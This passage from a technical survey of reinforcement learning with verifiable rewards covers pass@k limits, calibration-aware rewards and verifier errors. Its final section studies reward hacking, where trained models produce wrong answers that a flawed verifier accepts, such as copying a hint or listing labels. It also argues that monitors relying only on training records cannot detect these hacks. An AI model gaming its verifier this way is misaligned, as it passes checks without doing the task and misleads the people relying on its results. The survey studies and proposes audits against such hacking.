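Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave reasonable probability to the traces the trained models wrote. They concluded that RLVR makes a model produce more often the solutions it could already reach but does not add new ones, and that imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

Part of the base models' advantage could be luck. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore prefer to check the reasoning as well. But luck can't explain the programming results, since a random guess hardly ever passes a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read traces for the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of the six AIME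 problems they could judge.

A lower total can also include new successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of these changes would occur without training, because sampling is random. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.002 has a 60% chance of no success in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of at least one success in a second set of 256. In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence of new successes, Chen, Zheng and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

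The losses seem to come from problems that the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts prompts by how often the base model solves them and argues that training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a rare correct trace. Performance can hardly fall on prompts that the base model never solves.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* uses the earlier model of shared strategies to derive when this must cause the base model to overtake the trained one. If only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest prompt, training moves probability away from every strategy that can solve it, and the base model must do better at large $k$. If each prompt had its own policy, exact gradient ascent would never lower any pass rate, so this reversal would not occur. The theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't settle whether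 reinforcement learning adds new ones.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this by controlling which strategies a model was taught before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system, where some problems required finding the result of a calculation and others its starting value. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to work forwards, backwards or both ways on problems of two to five steps, then applied GRPO to problems of six to nine steps. Models taught one strategy levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards). Models taught both learned which to use for each problem and reached at least 95%. The models got better at carrying out the strategies they had been taught on longer problems, but no new strategy appeared.

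This supports Yue and colleagues on where strategies come from, but it also shows how much a model can gain by choosing among them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals and reaches a similar conclusion, reporting that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Other results show that trained models need not fall behind the base model. MaxRL usually had a higher pass@k than the base model at large $k$. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron*, whose developers reported better pass@k than the base model for $k$ up to 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to problems with no correct trace and argues for a curriculum.

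A softmax gives every trace some probability, so saying that a solution is "already in the base model" can only mean that it appears within a practical number of attempts. Raising a pass rate from one in a million to one half adds no solution in the strict sense, but for anyone using the model it is a new ability. Experiments on models with at most 32 billion parameters show that ordinary RLVR often loses rare solutions, but not that this loss is unavoidable.

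### Guessing and confidence

If a model's best answer has a chance $c$ of being right, giving that answer earns an average reward of $c$. Replying "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training on 0/1 rewards often makes models give more wrong answers and makes their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are right.

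One remedy is to penalize wrong answers but not abstentions. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, a model whose answer is right with probability $c$ gets an average reward of $2c - 1$ for answering, which beats abstaining only if $c$ is above one half. This builds a single threshold into the model, though a student checking homework and a doctor may need different ones.

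*Beyond Binary Rewards* instead has the model state its confidence, $\hat c$, along with its answer. It scores this number with a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score is such a rule. Subtracting it from the 0/1 reward $R$ gives $R - (\hat c - R)^2$, whose average is

$$c - \left[c(1-\hat c)^2 + (1-c)\,\hat c^2\right] = 2c\hat c - \hat c^2 = c^2 - (\hat c - c)^2.$$

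For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting $\hat c = c$, which earns $c^2$ on average. Since $c^2$ increases with $c$, the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average if the model states 5%, but −0.72 if it states 90%. A guess with honestly stated confidence is never worse on average than an abstention that earns 0, so the rule doesn't discourage guessing. But the stated confidence lets users recognize guesses and set their own threshold.

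The 0/1 reward and the scoring rule are both necessary. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only the Brier score, with a reward equivalent to $1 - (\hat c - R)^2$. Under this reward, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.76 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong earns 1 if the model states a confidence of 0. The scoring rule also has to be bounded. If the unbounded logarithmic score is added to the 0/1 reward, an answer with a 20% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 20% earns about −0.3 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that adding a bounded proper scoring rule to the 0/1 reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

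In its experiments, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while training with this combined reward improved it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination and aims to improve calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy.

### When the verifier is wrong

If the verifier makes mistakes, the pass rate is only the rate at which it accepts traces. Now let $c$ be the probability that a trace is really correct. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct trace with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false positive rate), whatever else the trace contains. The pass rate is then

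$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot c + \text{FPR}\,(1-c) = \text{FPR} + d\,c, \qquad d = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta\, p = d\,\nabla_\theta\, c$. If $d$ is positive, following the gradient still makes correct traces more likely, only more slowly. If $d$ is zero, there is nothing to learn, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* derives the same condition for GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation also changes the speed.

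To test this, *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 updates:

| Wrong traces accepted | Correct traces rejected | $d$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
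| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The sign of $d$ predicts the direction of change in every case. But the collapse at $d = -0.1$ is faster than such a small value should produce. *Rate or Fate?* suggests that the failing models wrote overlong traces, which the software automatically marked 0, lowering $d$ further.

The two runs with $d = 0.3$ differ because of GRPO's normalization. The difference between the weights of correct and wrong traces is $d/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If 13% of traces are correct, this is about 1.6 when the verifier only rejects correct traces and 0.7 when it only accepts wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* also predicts that noise with positive $d$ changes the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, but the runs were too short to test this.

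Random errors are easier to handle than those of a real verifier, which is usually a fixed program that accepts the same wrong traces every time. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct trace and, at the start of training, 1% of the wrong ones, so that $d = 0.99$. The accepted wrong traces receive the same reward as correct ones, so the policy may shift towards them. If it does, the false positive rate rises and $d$ falls, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

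*Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls such accepted wrong traces hacks, and works out when they spread. Let $h$ be the share of hacks among accepted traces, and let $g_C$, $g_H$ and $g_W$ be the mean scores of correct traces, hacks and rejected traces. Under exact gradient ascent with small steps, $h$ grows exactly when

$$(g_H - g_C)\cdot(g_C - g_W) + h\,\|g_H - g_C\|^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so hacks can spread more easily as they become more common. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct traces over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct traces. If there are only three possible traces (one correct, one hack and one rejected), each with its own logit, the first term is −1 and the second is $2h$. The hack's share of accepted traces then grows only if it is already more than half.

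Shared parameters can lower this threshold. In a simulated bandit where hacks began as 30% of accepted traces, their share grew from the start. Correctness, which equals $p(1-h)$, rose at first because the increase in acceptance outweighed the growth in the hacks' share, and then fell. When hacks started at 10%, correctness rose throughout.

The same reversal occurred in a language model. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it earned the reward. The half-billion-parameter model had first learned from examples, 30% of them correct and 30% hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This setup made hacking unusually easy, but similar behaviour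 occurs elsewhere. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but just listed the labels, because the verifier checked only those.

Not every error is this harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that wrong rewards have little effect if the traces that receive them are improbable enough at the start of training. The probability limit in their proof shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. They also show that rewarding partly correct solutions can slow learning if the model writes these much more often than complete ones, so a strict all-or-nothing test can be better than partial credit.

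The training record of prompts, traces and marks isn't enough to detect hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* compares two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted trace is correct and one in which some are hacks. The record has the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor that relies only on it can tell them apart. If we count a right answer with an invalid derivation as a hack, the same argument shows that marks for final answers can't identify which accepted derivations are valid. A person or program that checks the derivations can, but this adds information that the verifier didn't provide.

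*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses audits to check whether accepted traces are correct. It then changes the update to make hacks, the accepted traces that audits find incorrect, less likely. The change is limited to directions that don't slow the growth of acceptance, so that the probability removed from hacks goes to correct traces. On the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2% when the audits covered every accepted trace and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter.
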